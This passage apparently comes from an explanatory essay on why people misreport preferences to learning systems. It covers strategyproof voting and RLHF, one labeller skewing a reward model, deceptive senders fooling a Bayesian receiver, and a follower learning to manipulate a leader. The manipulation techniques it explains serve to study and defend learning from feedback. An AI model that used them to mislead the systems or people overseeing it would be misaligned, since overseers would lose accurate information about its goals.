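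P(c | r) = exp(β · r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c′)))

Here c is the person's answer, ψ(c) is the behaviour it stands for, and r is the reward for that behaviour. In the fitness app's Sunday question, the answer "train" stands for an evening at the gym. With β at 2, tapping it once raises the probability of "wants to train" from 0.5 to 0.88, as much as a real gym visit would.

The formula assumes that people answer as if they were choosing between the two evenings. But the result for the user depends on how the app uses the answer and how anyone who sees it reacts.

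Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training chatbots, usually relies on the same assumption. Labellers compare pairs of answers, the system fits a reward function to their comparisons, and the developers train the chatbot to score highly on that function. Estimating β from the data helps when labellers are careless. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) found that a learned β can make up for many systematic biases. Estimating β doesn't correct for consistent lying, because a consistent liar's choices look like those of a careful person with different goals.

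### The mean and the median

People have a reason to lie when a system has to balance their wishes against someone else's. Ann, Ben and Cal share an assistant with a setting that runs from 0, very tactful, to 1, very blunt. Ann wants 0.2, Ben 0.4 and Cal 0.9, and each of them likes a setting less the further it is from their favourite. The assistant could use the mean of their reports or the median, which is the middle one:

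| Reports from Ann, Ben and Cal | Mean | Median |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.9 (all honest) | 0.50 | 0.4 |
| 0, 0.4, 0.9 (Ann exaggerates) | 0.43 | 0.4 |
| 0.2, 0.4, 1 (Cal exaggerates) | 0.53 | 0.4 |
| 0.6, 0.4, 0.9 (Ann lies in the other direction) | 0.63 | 0.6 |

When the setting is the mean of the reports, Ann gains by reporting 0 and Cal by reporting 1. If both do so, Ben can get the 0.4 he wants by reporting 0.2, and then none of them can do better by changing their report. The assistant ends up with a reasonable setting, but all three reports are false.

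Under the median, nobody gains by lying. Ann can report anything below 0.4 without changing the result, and a report above 0.4 moves it further from the setting she wants. The same is true of Cal in the other direction, and Ben already has the setting he wants. Groups can't gain by coordinating their lies either. Hao and Duan (2026) trace this result to the economist Hervé Moulin in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*.

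### Why most rules can be manipulated

The median is an exception. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite studied rules that don't use chance, can produce at least three outcomes, and let people rank those outcomes in any order. They proved that the only strategyproof rule of this kind is a dictatorship, in which one person's favourite outcome always wins.

A voter can gain by misreporting a preference. For example, five friends are choosing where to spend an evening. Two vote for the gym and two for the bar, while the fifth likes the cinema best and the bar least. Voting for the cinema would leave the gym and the bar tied, so the fifth friend votes for the gym. A learner that treated each vote as the voter's first choice would wrongly conclude that three friends liked the gym best.

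With only two options, majority voting is strategyproof, because voting for the option you like less can never help you. The theorem also doesn't rule out the median if people's preferences are single-peaked, meaning that each person has one favourite setting and likes other settings less the further they are from it on either side. Without this restriction, people can gain by misreporting. If Ann liked 0.2 best but preferred 0.9 to 0.4 because she hated half-measures, she could report 0.9 and move the median from 0.4 to 0.9.

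Another way to discourage misreporting is to charge people for what their reports make others lose, as the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism does. Suppose going to the gym is worth £15 to Ann, while going to the bar is worth £10 each to Ben and Cal. If everyone is honest, the group goes to the bar, because its total value is £20. If Ann claimed that the gym was worth £25 to her, the group would go there, but she would be charged the £20 that Ben and Cal had lost. She would be £5 worse off than if she had been honest. The mechanism works only if people can pay and an extra pound is worth the same to them whatever the group chooses, and few chatbot users would agree to pay for giving their opinions.

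### One dishonest labeller

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) applies these ideas to labellers who want different things from the same system. Each labeller compares a fixed set of examples. Their true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as how warm or detailed an answer is, but they can compare the examples as if they had other weights. The goal is to maximise the labellers' average reward.

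An algorithm is strategyproof in their sense if a labeller can never get a higher expected reward by answering according to a false set of weights than by answering honestly, whatever the other labellers do. It is ε-strategyproof if lying can raise a labeller's expected reward by at most ε.

One of their examples can be read as a choice between two chatbot answers, judged by two labellers. Dana cares only about warmth, and Eli cares only about detail. Answer A scores 0.5 on both features, while answer B scores 0.75 on warmth and 0 on detail. If both labellers are honest, A wins with a total of 1 to B's 0.75. If Dana pretends to dislike detail as much as she likes warmth, A's total falls to 0.5 and B wins. Dana's reward then rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and Eli's falls from 0.5 to 0.

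A lie can harm the group far more than it benefits the liar. Suppose ten labellers each get a reward of just under 1 from answer A and nothing from answer B. An eleventh gets nothing from A and 0.01 from B. Answer B also rhymes, which none of them value. The eleventh labeller claims that rhyme is worth 10 to them, the most the system will accept. Because the other ten honestly report weights far below the maximum, this claim slightly outweighs all of theirs combined, and the system chooses B. The group loses nearly 10 in total reward, while the liar gains 0.01. Kleine Buening and colleagues use an example of this form to prove that one strategic labeller can ruin the result of an existing RLHF method for diverse preferences.

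Preventing such lies completely can also lead to much worse outcomes for the group. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, any strategyproof algorithm with k labellers can end up with as little as 1/k of the best achievable average reward, even with unlimited data. Imagine ten people who each have a different favourite, worth 1 to them and almost nothing to anyone else. They all share a second choice, worth 0.99 to each of them. The second choice would give them a total of 9.9, but if one person decided for everyone, that person would choose their own favourite, for a total of about 1. The proof turns the learning problem into an election and applies the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem.

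### A median for learned rewards

Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore settle for approximate strategyproofness. Their algorithm, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, applies the median to what it learns about each labeller:

1. For each labeller, it finds the weights that make their answers most probable, known as the maximum likelihood estimate (MLE).
2. It draws a region around each estimate that very probably contains the weights the labeller was using.
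3. It takes the median weight for each feature separately, and does this for every combination of weights that the regions allow.
4. It chooses the policy whose worst-case reward across all these medians is highest.

The algorithm relies on the strong assumption that the system can adjust each feature without affecting the others. The best policy then makes a feature as high as possible if its median weight is positive and as low as possible if it is negative. A labeller who wants more warmth gains nothing by exaggerating, since their weight is already positive. Dana's lie worked because the available answers bundled warmth with detail. Features are often linked in real answers too, as when a more detailed answer is usually longer.

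With probability at least 1 − δ, the gain from lying is at most

constant × κ × √((d + log(k/δ)) / n)

where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons each labeller makes. The coefficient κ is small if those comparisons cover all the policies the system might adopt. Four times as many comparisons per labeller halve the limit. If labellers could state their weights directly, honesty would be exactly optimal. A small incentive to lie remains because errors in estimating the weights can change the sign of a median.

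Kleine Buening and colleagues also give an upper bound on how far the chosen policy falls short of the best one. The part of this bound due to estimation errors is proportional to k/√n, where k is the number of labellers and n is the number of comparisons each one makes. If the number of labellers doubles, each must therefore make four times as many comparisons, or eight times as many in total, to keep that part about the same.

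The rest comes from using the median instead of the average, and the paper argues that it disappears as more people take part. It does if opinions are spread evenly around the average, but not if they are lopsided. If 60 per cent of labellers give humour a weight of −1 and 40 per cent give it 5, the average is 1.4 and the median is −1, however many labellers there are. The algorithm would remove humour even though including it would raise the average reward.

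*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes a similar compromise, a method that limits but doesn't eliminate what groups can gain by misreporting. Both approaches may be good enough in practice, since few labellers would bother to work out a lie that gained them almost nothing.

### When the strength of a preference counts

A Boltzmann-rational person chooses more consistently when they prefer one option more strongly, so their choices indicate the strength of their preference. But if a system gives more weight to strong preferences, people have a reason to appear more certain than they are.

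Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, prove that labellers can gain by exaggerating their preferences in standard RLHF, which pools everyone's comparisons. Under their assumptions, the trained system has the same average effect on people as a lottery that picks a labeller at random for each question and gives the answer they would choose. If one of ten labellers slightly prefers blunt answers and honestly chooses them 62 per cent of the time, they add 6.2 percentage points to the system's rate of blunt answers. If they always choose blunt answers, they add 10. More exaggeration always helps, so labellers gain most by always choosing the kind of answer they prefer, even if the preference is slight.

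If everyone always chooses the answer they prefer, labellers can no longer exaggerate and the system becomes strategyproof. It then works like a vote on each question, and each labeller's choices show which answers they prefer but not by how much. This is consistent with the limit proved by Kleine Buening and colleagues, which comes from cases where a system has to choose one of many options. Here the system decides each question separately between two answers, so a labeller can't improve the result on one question by lying about another.

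Ignoring the strength of preferences can still do a lot of harm. If nine people prefer blunt answers by 0.1 each and one prefers tactful answers by 2, tactful answers are better overall, but the lottery gives blunt ones 90 per cent of the time. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the loss from such lotteries has no limit in the worst case. The loss was limited in the four sets of real choices they examined, which concerned kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers. They treated all these choices as sincere, so the results measure the loss a strategyproof rule would cause but not how much people lie.

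Labellers can also gain by pretending to dislike a popular alternative. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) cites Siththaranjan and colleagues, who showed that RLHF can implicitly use the Borda count, in which an option scores a point each time someone ranks it above another option. Suppose three labellers rank three answers in the order A, B, C, and two rank them B, A, C. Answer A wins with 8 points to B's 7. If the two who prefer B pretend to like A least, by choosing C whenever they compare A with C, A drops to 6 points and B wins.

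### Several people sharing one machine

Watching people's behaviour instead of asking them questions doesn't remove their incentive to mislead. In cooperative IRL, also called an assistance game, the robot serves only one person. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) consider a robot that serves several people who want different things. Each person demonstrates what they want, and the robot then tries to maximise the sum of their rewards, so the demonstrations act as votes. If people care much more about what the robot does than about the demonstrations, Gibbard's theorem applies.

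Maximum entropy IRL is easy to manipulate in this way because it matches the average features of everyone's demonstrations. Suppose two housemates share an app that learns from their evenings apart and then books their evenings together. Gita wants to spend 70 per cent of the shared evenings at the gym and Hugo wants 30 per cent, so if both behave honestly, the app books the gym for 50 per cent. If Gita goes to the gym every evening while the app is learning, the figure rises to 65 per cent. If Hugo responds by never going, it returns to 50 per cent, after weeks in which neither spent their evenings as they wanted.

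Fickinger and colleagues tested manipulation in a small simulated grid world with two people. The person they studied did best by demonstrating honestly when the other person had similar goals, but did better by taking a misleading route when the other person's goals were quite different.

A misleading demonstration does cost something, as Gita and Hugo found. In a follow-up with nearly the same title, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) show that this cost can make people honest. Suppose three people vote on three options by trying one each, and the robot then carries out the winner, choosing at random if there is a tie. The options are worth 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 to one voter, and the other two voters have chosen the second and third. The possible results for that voter are:

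| Vote | Value of the robot's choice | Value of the voter's own trial | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honest, for the first option | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.83 |
| Strategic, for the second option | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.80 |

The voter would lie if they cared only about the robot's choice, but honesty is better for them when their own trial matters just as much. The share of possible ways to value the three options that can make lying worthwhile falls from one third to one ninth. If people care enough about their own trials, nobody gains by lying. In the follow-up's grid world, a strategic person became honest only when they gave their own demonstration about 100 times as much weight as the robot's later behaviour.

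Even honest demonstrations may reveal too little. Suppose one person values three options at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and another values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6. The first person will demonstrate the first option and the second person the third, though the second option has the highest total value. Fickinger and colleagues propose a robot that lets people carry out each option only once, so they work down from their favourite and reveal their full ranking.

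Fickinger and colleagues give the real-world example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot. In 2016, pranksters on Twitter taught it to make racist remarks in less than a day. Fickinger and colleagues suggest that this wouldn't have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where offensive posts have consequences. But people also hide their opinions from their employers, much as the drinker hid a preference from the insurer. A demonstration that has consequences for the person is good evidence of their goals only if nobody else is rewarding the false behaviour.

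### Paying for answers that nobody can check

Honesty is easier to reward when answers can be checked later. Hao and Duan consider a navigation service that asks drivers about traffic and later checks their answers against sensors in the road. Their method gives more influence to drivers whose answers turn out to be accurate, and they prove that this makes honest reporting worthwhile. Taking the median of the answers does worse here because it doesn't give more weight to drivers who have been accurate. Hao and Duan's method depends on this later check, so it can't be used to find out whether Cal really likes blunt answers, which no sensor can measure.

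Drazen Prelec, who helped develop the theory of self-signalling, proposed a method for such questions in 2004. His Bayesian truth serum asks people for their own answer and for a prediction of how others will answer. They earn one score for an accurate prediction and another for their own answer:

score = ln(share of people who gave this answer / average predicted share)

An answer scores well if it is more common than the geometric mean of people's predictions of how common it would be. This rewards honesty because people who have a taste usually expect it to be more common than other people do.

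Suppose everyone in a town knows that either 60 or 20 per cent of residents prefer drinking to training, and starts out thinking the two equally likely. Drinkers treat their own taste as evidence for the higher figure, so they predict a share of 50 per cent on average. Trainers predict 33 per cent. If everyone is honest, the scores are:

| True share of drinkers | Score for answering "drink" | Score for answering "train" |
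| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 0.34 | −0.34 |
| 20% | −0.59 | 0.24 |

A drinker thinks the higher share has a probability of 0.75, so he or she expects to score 0.11 by answering honestly and −0.19 by lying. A trainer expects to score 0.05 by answering honestly and −0.28 by lying.

The truth serum works only if the group is large and people start with the same beliefs about it and update them by Bayes' rule. Two people must also draw the same conclusions about everyone else if and only if they have the same taste. Even then, honesty is a person's best choice only if they expect the others to be honest.

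Peer prediction, which Miller and colleagues proposed in 2005, asks only for the person's own answer. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) explains that the method relies on honest and informative answers being more useful for predicting what others will say. In the same town, the system would forecast a 50 per cent chance that another resident says "drink" if the person answers "drink", and a 33 per cent chance if the person answers "train". It would then deduct the squared error of the forecast from the person's payment. A drinker expects to lose 0.25 by being honest and 0.28 by lying, while a trainer expects to lose 0.22 by being honest and 0.25 by lying. The designer has to know the residents' shared starting beliefs to make these forecasts.

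But if everyone in the town says "train", each person loses only 0.11. They all earn more by hiding the drinkers than by answering honestly, and no drinker gains by being the only one to tell the truth. Later versions reduce this problem by comparing people's answers across many questions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) suggests peer prediction and the truth serum for getting honest feedback for RLHF. Neither would be reliable on a topic where social pressure already leads most people to give the same false answer.

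### Pressure, denial and missing preferences

A strategyproof rule ensures that people can't gain by lying, but they may not lose anything by it either. Under the median rule, Cal gets a setting of 0.4 whether he reports 0.9 or 0.5. If he would be even slightly embarrassed to admit how blunt he wants the assistant to be, he has a reason to report 0.5. The assistant would still choose the right setting for the group, but a learner that used his report to infer what he wanted would get it wrong.

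A payment can outweigh embarrassment only if it is large enough. In the truth serum example, a drinker expects to score about 0.30 more by being honest than by lying. If the insurer could see the answer and admitting to drinking cost the drinker 3, the app would have to pay about 10 per point to make honesty worthwhile. The app's designers would rarely know how much to pay, and keeping the answers from the insurer would probably be cheaper.

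Some people have no settled preference to report. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that labellers' answers often don't represent a genuine preference, and that researchers should establish what the answers measure before or while they improve how systems use those answers. Paying labellers might encourage them to think harder about a question, but they may then report a preference they have only just formed.

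The gym member in denial would reason about the town the way a trainer does, so they would expect to score 0.05 by saying "train" and −0.28 by saying "drink". Paying more for honesty would only give them a stronger reason to say "train".

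## Which remedies work, and under what conditions?

When paying people for honest answers fails or costs too much, it may be easier to deal with their reason for hiding their goals. Other remedies leave that reason in place and rely on evidence that is harder to fake.

### Removing the reason to hide

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* defines a game in which a person and a robot receive the same payoff, but only the person knows the reward function at first. Both know the prior probability of each possible reward function, and each sees the other's actions. Because the robot's payoff is the person's reward, a robot that watches someone make coffee learns to bring them coffee rather than to get coffee for itself.

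A person in this game gains nothing by misleading the robot, because a misled robot would serve them worse. But they may do better by not behaving naturally. In the paper's example, someone needs paperclips and staples. Each paperclip is worth θ to them and each staple 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The person makes two items while the robot watches, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

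Suppose θ is 0.49, so the person likes staples very slightly more. Someone acting alone would make two staples. A robot that expects this behaviour would learn only that θ is below 0.5, and it would make 90 staples. If the person makes one of each instead, the robot infers that they value both equally and makes 50 of each:

Two staples, then 90 more: 0.51 × 92 = 46.9

One of each, then 50 of each: (0.49 + 0.51) × 51 = 51

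The person gains about 4.1 from the robot's work by giving up 0.02 on their own two items. When both sides anticipate this, the person makes one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55. The paper concludes that a helpful person will often teach the robot rather than act as if alone, even when the robot expects them to act as if alone.

The researchers also simulated a robot that used maximum entropy IRL to learn which parts of a map were valuable. Across 500 randomly chosen reward functions, the robot learned more from demonstrations designed to teach it than from demonstrations that maximised reward. In one case, the reward-maximising demonstrator went straight to the best spot and stayed there, while the teaching demonstrator visited both good areas.

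Cooperative IRL assumes that people know their own reward function. The gym member in denial does not, and *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) notes that people may lack adequate conscious access to their preferences. Cooperative IRL also assumes that no third party benefits from what the machine learns. The parent in the custody dispute could have an app that served them perfectly and still go to the gym just to create phone records that the other side might obtain. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* distinguishes "vertical" coordination between a person and a machine from "horizontal" coordination between people. Cooperative IRL deals with the vertical kind, but the parent, the insurer's customer and Kuran's greengrocer all hide their goals from other people.

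Designers would therefore also have to keep the information away from those people, for example by storing it only on the phone and deleting it after use. The parent would have to believe this protection worked before changing their behaviour. If the machine serves several people who want different things, they may have a reason to mislead it even when no outsider is involved. However, Fickinger and colleagues showed that this reason disappears when people earn enough of their reward through their own actions.

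### Telling teaching from ordinary behaviour

In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) call a cooperative person literal if they simply pursue the goal and pedagogic if they choose actions to inform the robot. The robot can't always tell which kind of person it is working with, and Milli and Dragan asked whether it does more harm to mistake a literal person for a pedagogic one or the reverse.

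In their example, a robot has to find out whether it may walk on the grass. If the grass is allowed, a literal person is equally likely to walk on the grass or the pavement, while a pedagogic person always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. If the grass is forbidden, both use the pavement. Suppose the robot starts with a 50 per cent probability that the grass is forbidden, then sees someone on the pavement. A robot that assumes the person is literal raises that probability to two thirds. A robot that assumes the person is pedagogic raises it to 100 per cent, because a pedagogic person would have used the grass if it were allowed. If the grass is allowed and the person was literal but happened to take the pavement, the second robot is certain that the grass is forbidden, and wrong. If the person was pedagogic, the first robot is right to lean towards forbidden but less sure than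 it could be.

Milli and Dragan proved that this asymmetry holds in every game where the two sides share a payoff. Writing U for the payoff, with the person first and the robot's expectation second:

U(pedagogic, pedagogic) ≥ U(pedagogic, literal) ≥ U(literal, literal) ≥ U(literal, pedagogic)

A person who teaches does at least as well with a robot that expects teaching as with one that expects literal behaviour, because the robot that expects teaching responds to it in the best possible way. With a robot that expects literal behaviour, a person who teaches does at least as well as one who behaves literally, because a teacher changes their behaviour only to improve the result with that robot. A person who behaves literally does at least as well with a robot that expects this as with one that expects teaching, because the robot that expects literal behaviour responds to it in the best possible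 way. Wrongly expecting teaching therefore never gives a better result than wrongly expecting literal behaviour.

They checked this against an earlier experiment in which 60 people moved through a grid to a goal worth 10 points. Each of three tile colours was either safe or lost the participant 2 points per tile, giving eight possible reward functions. Some participants earned money only for their own points. The others were told that another person would learn from their route, and that this learner's points would be added to their bonus. This second group visited more of the safe colours and sometimes looped over safe tiles.

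As the proof predicts, assuming that people were teaching when they were acting literally gave worse results than assuming that they were acting literally when they were teaching. Assuming literal behaviour also worked at least as well as assuming teaching when people were trying to teach, which the proof doesn't predict. Milli and Dragan suggest that people vary in how much they teach, and they found some support for this, but estimating how much each person taught didn't help. As in Alice's paper, a model that predicted people's actions better didn't always identify their goals better.

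This advice is useful for a system that learns from a mixture of ordinary and instructive choices, as an AI trained on the ultimatum game players would. But it doesn't apply to people who hide their goals. The proof's second step requires that people depart from literal behaviour only to help the robot, and the watched drinker does so to mislead the insurer. Taking that drinker's gym visits literally produced the false probability of 0.998.

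### Changing who is watching

When the person has a reason to mislead an audience, the learner can include that audience in its model and look for times when it is absent. The advantage can be large. In the gym-and-bar example, the insurer's premium reduced the reward for being seen at the bar by 3, and β was 2. We can compare watched and unwatched evenings by the evidence each provides, which is the natural logarithm of the factor by which it multiplies the odds on the truth, measured in nats. An evening that multiplies the odds by e, or about 2.7, provides 1 nat, and one that divides them by e provides −1. The nats from separate evenings add up.

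Suppose the person wants to drink, and the learner knows the cost. On an unwatched evening, a bar visit provides 2 nats of evidence for the truth and a gym visit provides −2. On a watched evening, a bar visit provides about 4 nats, but it is rare, and a gym visit provides about −0.018. The averages are:

Unwatched: 0.881 × 2 − 0.119 × 2 = 1.52 nats

Watched: 0.0180 × 3.98 − 0.982 × 0.0178 = 0.054 nats

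An unwatched evening therefore provides about 28 times as much evidence as a watched one, on average. If the person wants to train, the ratio is about 92, because people who want to train and people who want to drink behave almost identically when watched.

Varying the audience also helps when the learner doesn't know how much someone dislikes being seen at the bar. If the person goes to the gym on 98.2 per cent of watched evenings, the learner can infer only that this dislike and their taste for the gym relative to the bar add up to 2. If they go on 12 per cent of unwatched evenings, their taste for the gym relative to the bar is −1, so their dislike of being seen must be 3. The example of the repaired buses used two environments in the same way, and the charity study did something similar with a flyer that let people avoid the fundraiser. The comparison assumes that β is the same on both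 kinds of evening and that the evenings are otherwise alike. If the unwatched evenings are all holidays, the difference may reflect the holidays. Choosing at random which evenings are watched would avoid this problem.

However, the learner needs records of evenings that the person considers unwatched. It can get them if the person doesn't mind being recorded by it, as with an app whose records the insurer can't obtain. If the learner is the insurer, it can get them only by recording in secret, because the person would otherwise consider those evenings watched.

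Secret recording raises a problem of consent. People who agree to it know that their evenings are no longer unwatched. If they are recorded without agreeing, a system built to learn what people want has to ignore one of the few wishes they have made clear, which is to keep this observer from knowing the goal.

It also stops working once people suspect it. Suppose the drinker thinks there is some chance that the insurer is recording an apparently private evening. The expected cost of going to the bar is that chance multiplied by 3. If the learner assumes that the drinker feels unobserved, it draws these conclusions:

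| Drinker's estimate of the chance of being recorded | Evenings at the gym | Preference the learner infers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 12% | Bar, by 1 |
| 1/3 | 50% | None |
| 2/3 | 88% | Gym, by 1 |
| 1 | 98.2% | Gym, by 2 |

A drinker who sees a two-thirds chance of being observed behaves exactly like an unobserved trainer, and the learner is as wrong as if it did not account for the premium. The insurer would also tend to cause this suspicion by using what it had learned, since customers whose premiums rose after a private evening could guess why.

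Even a truly private evening doesn't help with denial, because the gym member is their own audience.

### Trying informative situations

An observer can also learn more by changing a person's circumstances, as *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* recommends. The paper sets a modest goal, called strategic identifiability. The leader (the observer) only has to estimate the follower's (the person's) reward function accurately enough to choose a good policy.

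Suppose an insurer has always added a surcharge of 3 for each bar visit and wants to know what would happen if it lowered the surcharge to 1. One customer values the bar 1 point more than the gym and loses 1 point for each unit of surcharge. Another values the bar 4 points more and loses 2 points for each unit. At a surcharge of 3, both prefer the gym by 2 points and go there on 98.2 per cent of evenings. At a surcharge of 1, the first customer is indifferent and goes to the gym on 50 per cent of evenings, while the second prefers the bar by 2 points and goes to the gym on only 1.8 per cent. A few weeks of records at the new surcharge would therefore distinguish the two customers, which no amount of records at the old one could do.

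The paper's algorithm chooses such experiments systematically. It models the follower's reward as a weighted sum of known features and first tries a varied set of policies to estimate the weights roughly. After each response, it finds the weights that best explain all the responses, then picks the policy whose next response should most reduce the remaining uncertainty. It estimates that reduction using Fisher information, a standard measure of how sharply data can distinguish between nearby values. A policy scores poorly if nearly everyone would respond to it in the same way, as they would to the surcharge of 3 here.

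In a simulated wildlife park, with a ranger as leader and a poacher as follower, the algorithm matched or beat the alternatives across 50 runs, even though some of them had the advantage of learning from players already in equilibrium. The theoretical guarantee is harder to use in practice, because the initial phase may have to be exponentially longer when the follower chooses more consistently or has stronger preferences. The algorithm can run with a shorter initial phase, but then the guarantee doesn't apply.

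The method assumes that the follower responds to each policy according to their true reward, but a poacher who knows that the ranger is experimenting may not. Birmpas and colleagues had shown how a follower can choose the most profitable false preferences, assuming they know the leader's payoffs. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2023) removed that assumption in *Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer*. Their follower starts with no information about the leader's payoffs, acts on various invented preferences, and observes how the leader responds. The follower can learn the best way to manipulate the leader in a number of trials that grows only polynomially with the size of the game. Repeated experiments can therefore give the follower information about the leader too.

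*Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* uses another poacher to show that the leader can reduce the benefit of pretending. A ranger can patrol only one of two areas at a time. A successful raid on area 1 is worth 3 to the poacher when prices are high and 1 when they are low, and the poacher loses 1 if caught. If the ranger knew that prices were high, they would patrol area 1 three quarters of the time, and the poacher would gain nothing on average by raiding it. If the ranger knew that prices were low, they would divide their time equally between the areas. A poacher facing high prices can behave as if prices were low, get the equal patrols, and gain an average of ½ × 3 − ½ × 1 = 1 per raid on area 1.

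The ranger can counter the deception by patrolling area 1 very slightly more than half the time when prices seem low. A poacher who really faces low prices then prefers area 2. A poacher who is only pretending must also raid area 2 to keep up the pretence, but loses money there because a raid on that area is worth little to them, so they do better by behaving honestly. The change barely reduces the ranger's payoff, which averages about 0.25, compared with 0 if the ranger had ignored the deception.

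This works because people with different goals would lose different amounts by keeping up the same pretence, like the trainers and drinkers when the gym opened at dawn. The ranger also has to know every type of poacher they might face, how likely each type is, and what each one wants. Even then, finding the best policy of this kind, or a good approximation to it, is computationally intractable in general. An insurer that knew this much would have little left to learn about its customers' goals in general, but it could still find out which type each customer was.

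### Asking about what is unclear

When someone has nothing to hide, a direct question can replace many observations. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, consider a person teaching a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee across a table. They guide the arm by hand, concentrate on keeping the cup upright, and pass a laptop at varying distances. The robot can't tell whether they don't care about the laptop or were too busy to think about it. Merker and colleagues express this by giving each feature of the task its own rationality parameter:

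P(demonstration) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢ · θᵢ · φᵢ)

Here φᵢ measures a feature such as distance from the laptop, θᵢ is how much the person values it, and βᵢ is how much attention they paid to it. If either θᵢ or βᵢ is zero, the feature has no effect on the demonstration, so more demonstrations of the same kind can't show which of the two is zero.

The robot looks for features that vary a lot between demonstrations, since people tend to keep a feature steady when they are attending to it. It compares this variation with that of simulated demonstrators who do and don't care about the feature. It then names the feature in a sentence such as "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop" and asks for new demonstrations. When it learns from these, it assumes the person was attending to the feature it named.

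Merker and colleagues tested the questions on 12 people with a real robot arm. Each person gave demonstrations after hearing which feature the robot was uncertain about, after watching the robot try the task, and after a plain request for more. On a scale where 1 covers the full range of possible rewards, the robot's reward improved by 0.021 after the explanation. It got worse by 0.018 after the plain request and by 0.016 after people watched the robot. After only watching the robot, people often misjudged which feature it was having trouble with.

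The improvement depended on how the robot used the answers. When it treated all demonstrations alike, its reward got worse by 0.017 even after the explanation. When it gave extra weight to the new demonstrations from all three conditions, the differences between the conditions were no longer statistically significant. So the question may have helped mainly by giving the robot information about what people were attending to. The explanation always named the right feature, and participants had been told all four goals beforehand, so the study couldn't show whether the method finds goals that researchers don't already know.

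Nobody in the study had a reason to hide anything, and the method would have trouble with someone who did. The watched drinker goes to the gym on 98 evenings in 100. The robot's rule treats such consistency as a sign that the person is attending to what they want, so the robot would not ask. In settings with many features, Merker and colleagues also use a language model to remove those that a typical person wouldn't consider necessary for the task. This spares people pointless questions, but it could also remove a feature tied to an unusual or embarrassing wish before the robot could ask about it.

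If the robot did ask, the drinker could lie. An app might learn more by asking about the situation than about the motive, for example whether anyone else sees the person's location records. That question is easier to answer honestly, and the app could use the answer to decide whether to trust the gym visits. The question would not help with the gym member in denial, who would correctly say that nobody else sees the records.

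### Noticing behaviour that does not fit

A learner can also check whether any of its explanations fits the behaviour it sees, as the observer proposed by Alon and colleagues does. In one of their simulations, a sender and a receiver play 12 rounds of the ultimatum game. The receiver assumes that the sender either makes random offers or bargains to keep as much money as possible, and uses Bayesian IRL to work out which. Rejecting low offers can bring better ones from a bargainer but has no effect on a random sender, so the receiver should accept whatever a random sender offers.

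A deceptive sender exploits this by opening with a generous offer that a bargainer would hardly ever make, so the receiver concludes that the offers are random. The sender then makes much lower offers, and the receiver keeps accepting them. The receiver can't detect the trick using Bayes' rule, because a random sender is as likely to produce a run of low offers as any other sequence. The sender ends up with 40 to 70 per cent more than the receiver expected it to keep.

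Alon and colleagues add two checks. The first is whether the offers look as varied as they should. The receiver compresses the sequence of offers with gzip, a common file-compression program, and compares its compressed size with that of simulated sequences, since repetitive sequences shrink more. The second is whether the receiver's total earnings fall within the range it expected. If the sender's behaviour fails the checks for every type of sender the receiver knows, the receiver rejects all further offers. A sender that anticipates this has to vary its offers and keep the receiver's total plausible, which leaves more for the receiver.

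The checks work in this game because the sender can't profit from pretending to be random without eventually leaving the receiver with less than a random sender would. In other cases, the pretence itself is profitable, as it is for the drinker who misses the gym exactly as often as someone who trains. An insurer could still compare medical claims. If a group of customers who appeared to train made as many claims as drinkers, the insurer would know that some of them were hiding something, but not which ones.

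Stricter checks also cause more false alarms. In the simulations, they led the receiver to mistake genuinely random senders for deceivers and reject their offers, which reduced the receiver's earnings. Refusing to cooperate may be sensible against an opponent, but an app meant to help its user should become less confident instead. It could add other explanations to its model or leave more decisions to the user.

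### Using lies as a clue

All of these remedies still need normative assumptions. Comparing watched and unwatched evenings shows how an audience changes behaviour, but treating the unwatched choice as the one the person really wants is a further assumption. It can be wrong, because someone may tell their friends they are training so that the friends will hold them to it, and may be glad of the pressure.

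Stuart Armstrong suggests one such assumption in *Using lying to detect human values*. He points out that people can often tell from someone's hesitation or facial expression that they are lying about their values. This is puzzling if behaviour alone can't establish anyone's values. His explanation is that people have a model of their own values and use it to interpret others. Their own values therefore feel like facts to them, and lying about those values produces the same signs as lying about facts.

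He proposes training an AI system to detect lies about facts that researchers can check, then applying it to statements about values and preferences. The normative assumption is that lying about values resembles lying about facts. If so, the system could learn from people's statements without treating them all as true.

The proposal is most promising for deliberate misreporting, but the detector would have to be very accurate. Suppose 5 per cent of people lie about preferring the gym, and a detector catches 80 per cent of the lies but also flags 10 per cent of honest answers. Out of 1,000 people, it would flag 40 liars and 95 honest people, so only about 30 per cent of the people flagged would be lying. An app that treated every flagged person as a secret drinker would make more mistakes than one that believed everybody. The first app would do better to treat the flag as weak evidence and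 combine it with other records.

Detecting a lie also doesn't always reveal the truth. If there are only two options, someone who lies about preferring one presumably prefers the other, but if someone lies about loving jazz, we still don't know what music they like. One reader commented that "I value animals" conveys little, while "I value animals more than economic growth" would be more informative. A claim is also easier to recognise as false if it includes what the person would give up for a value.

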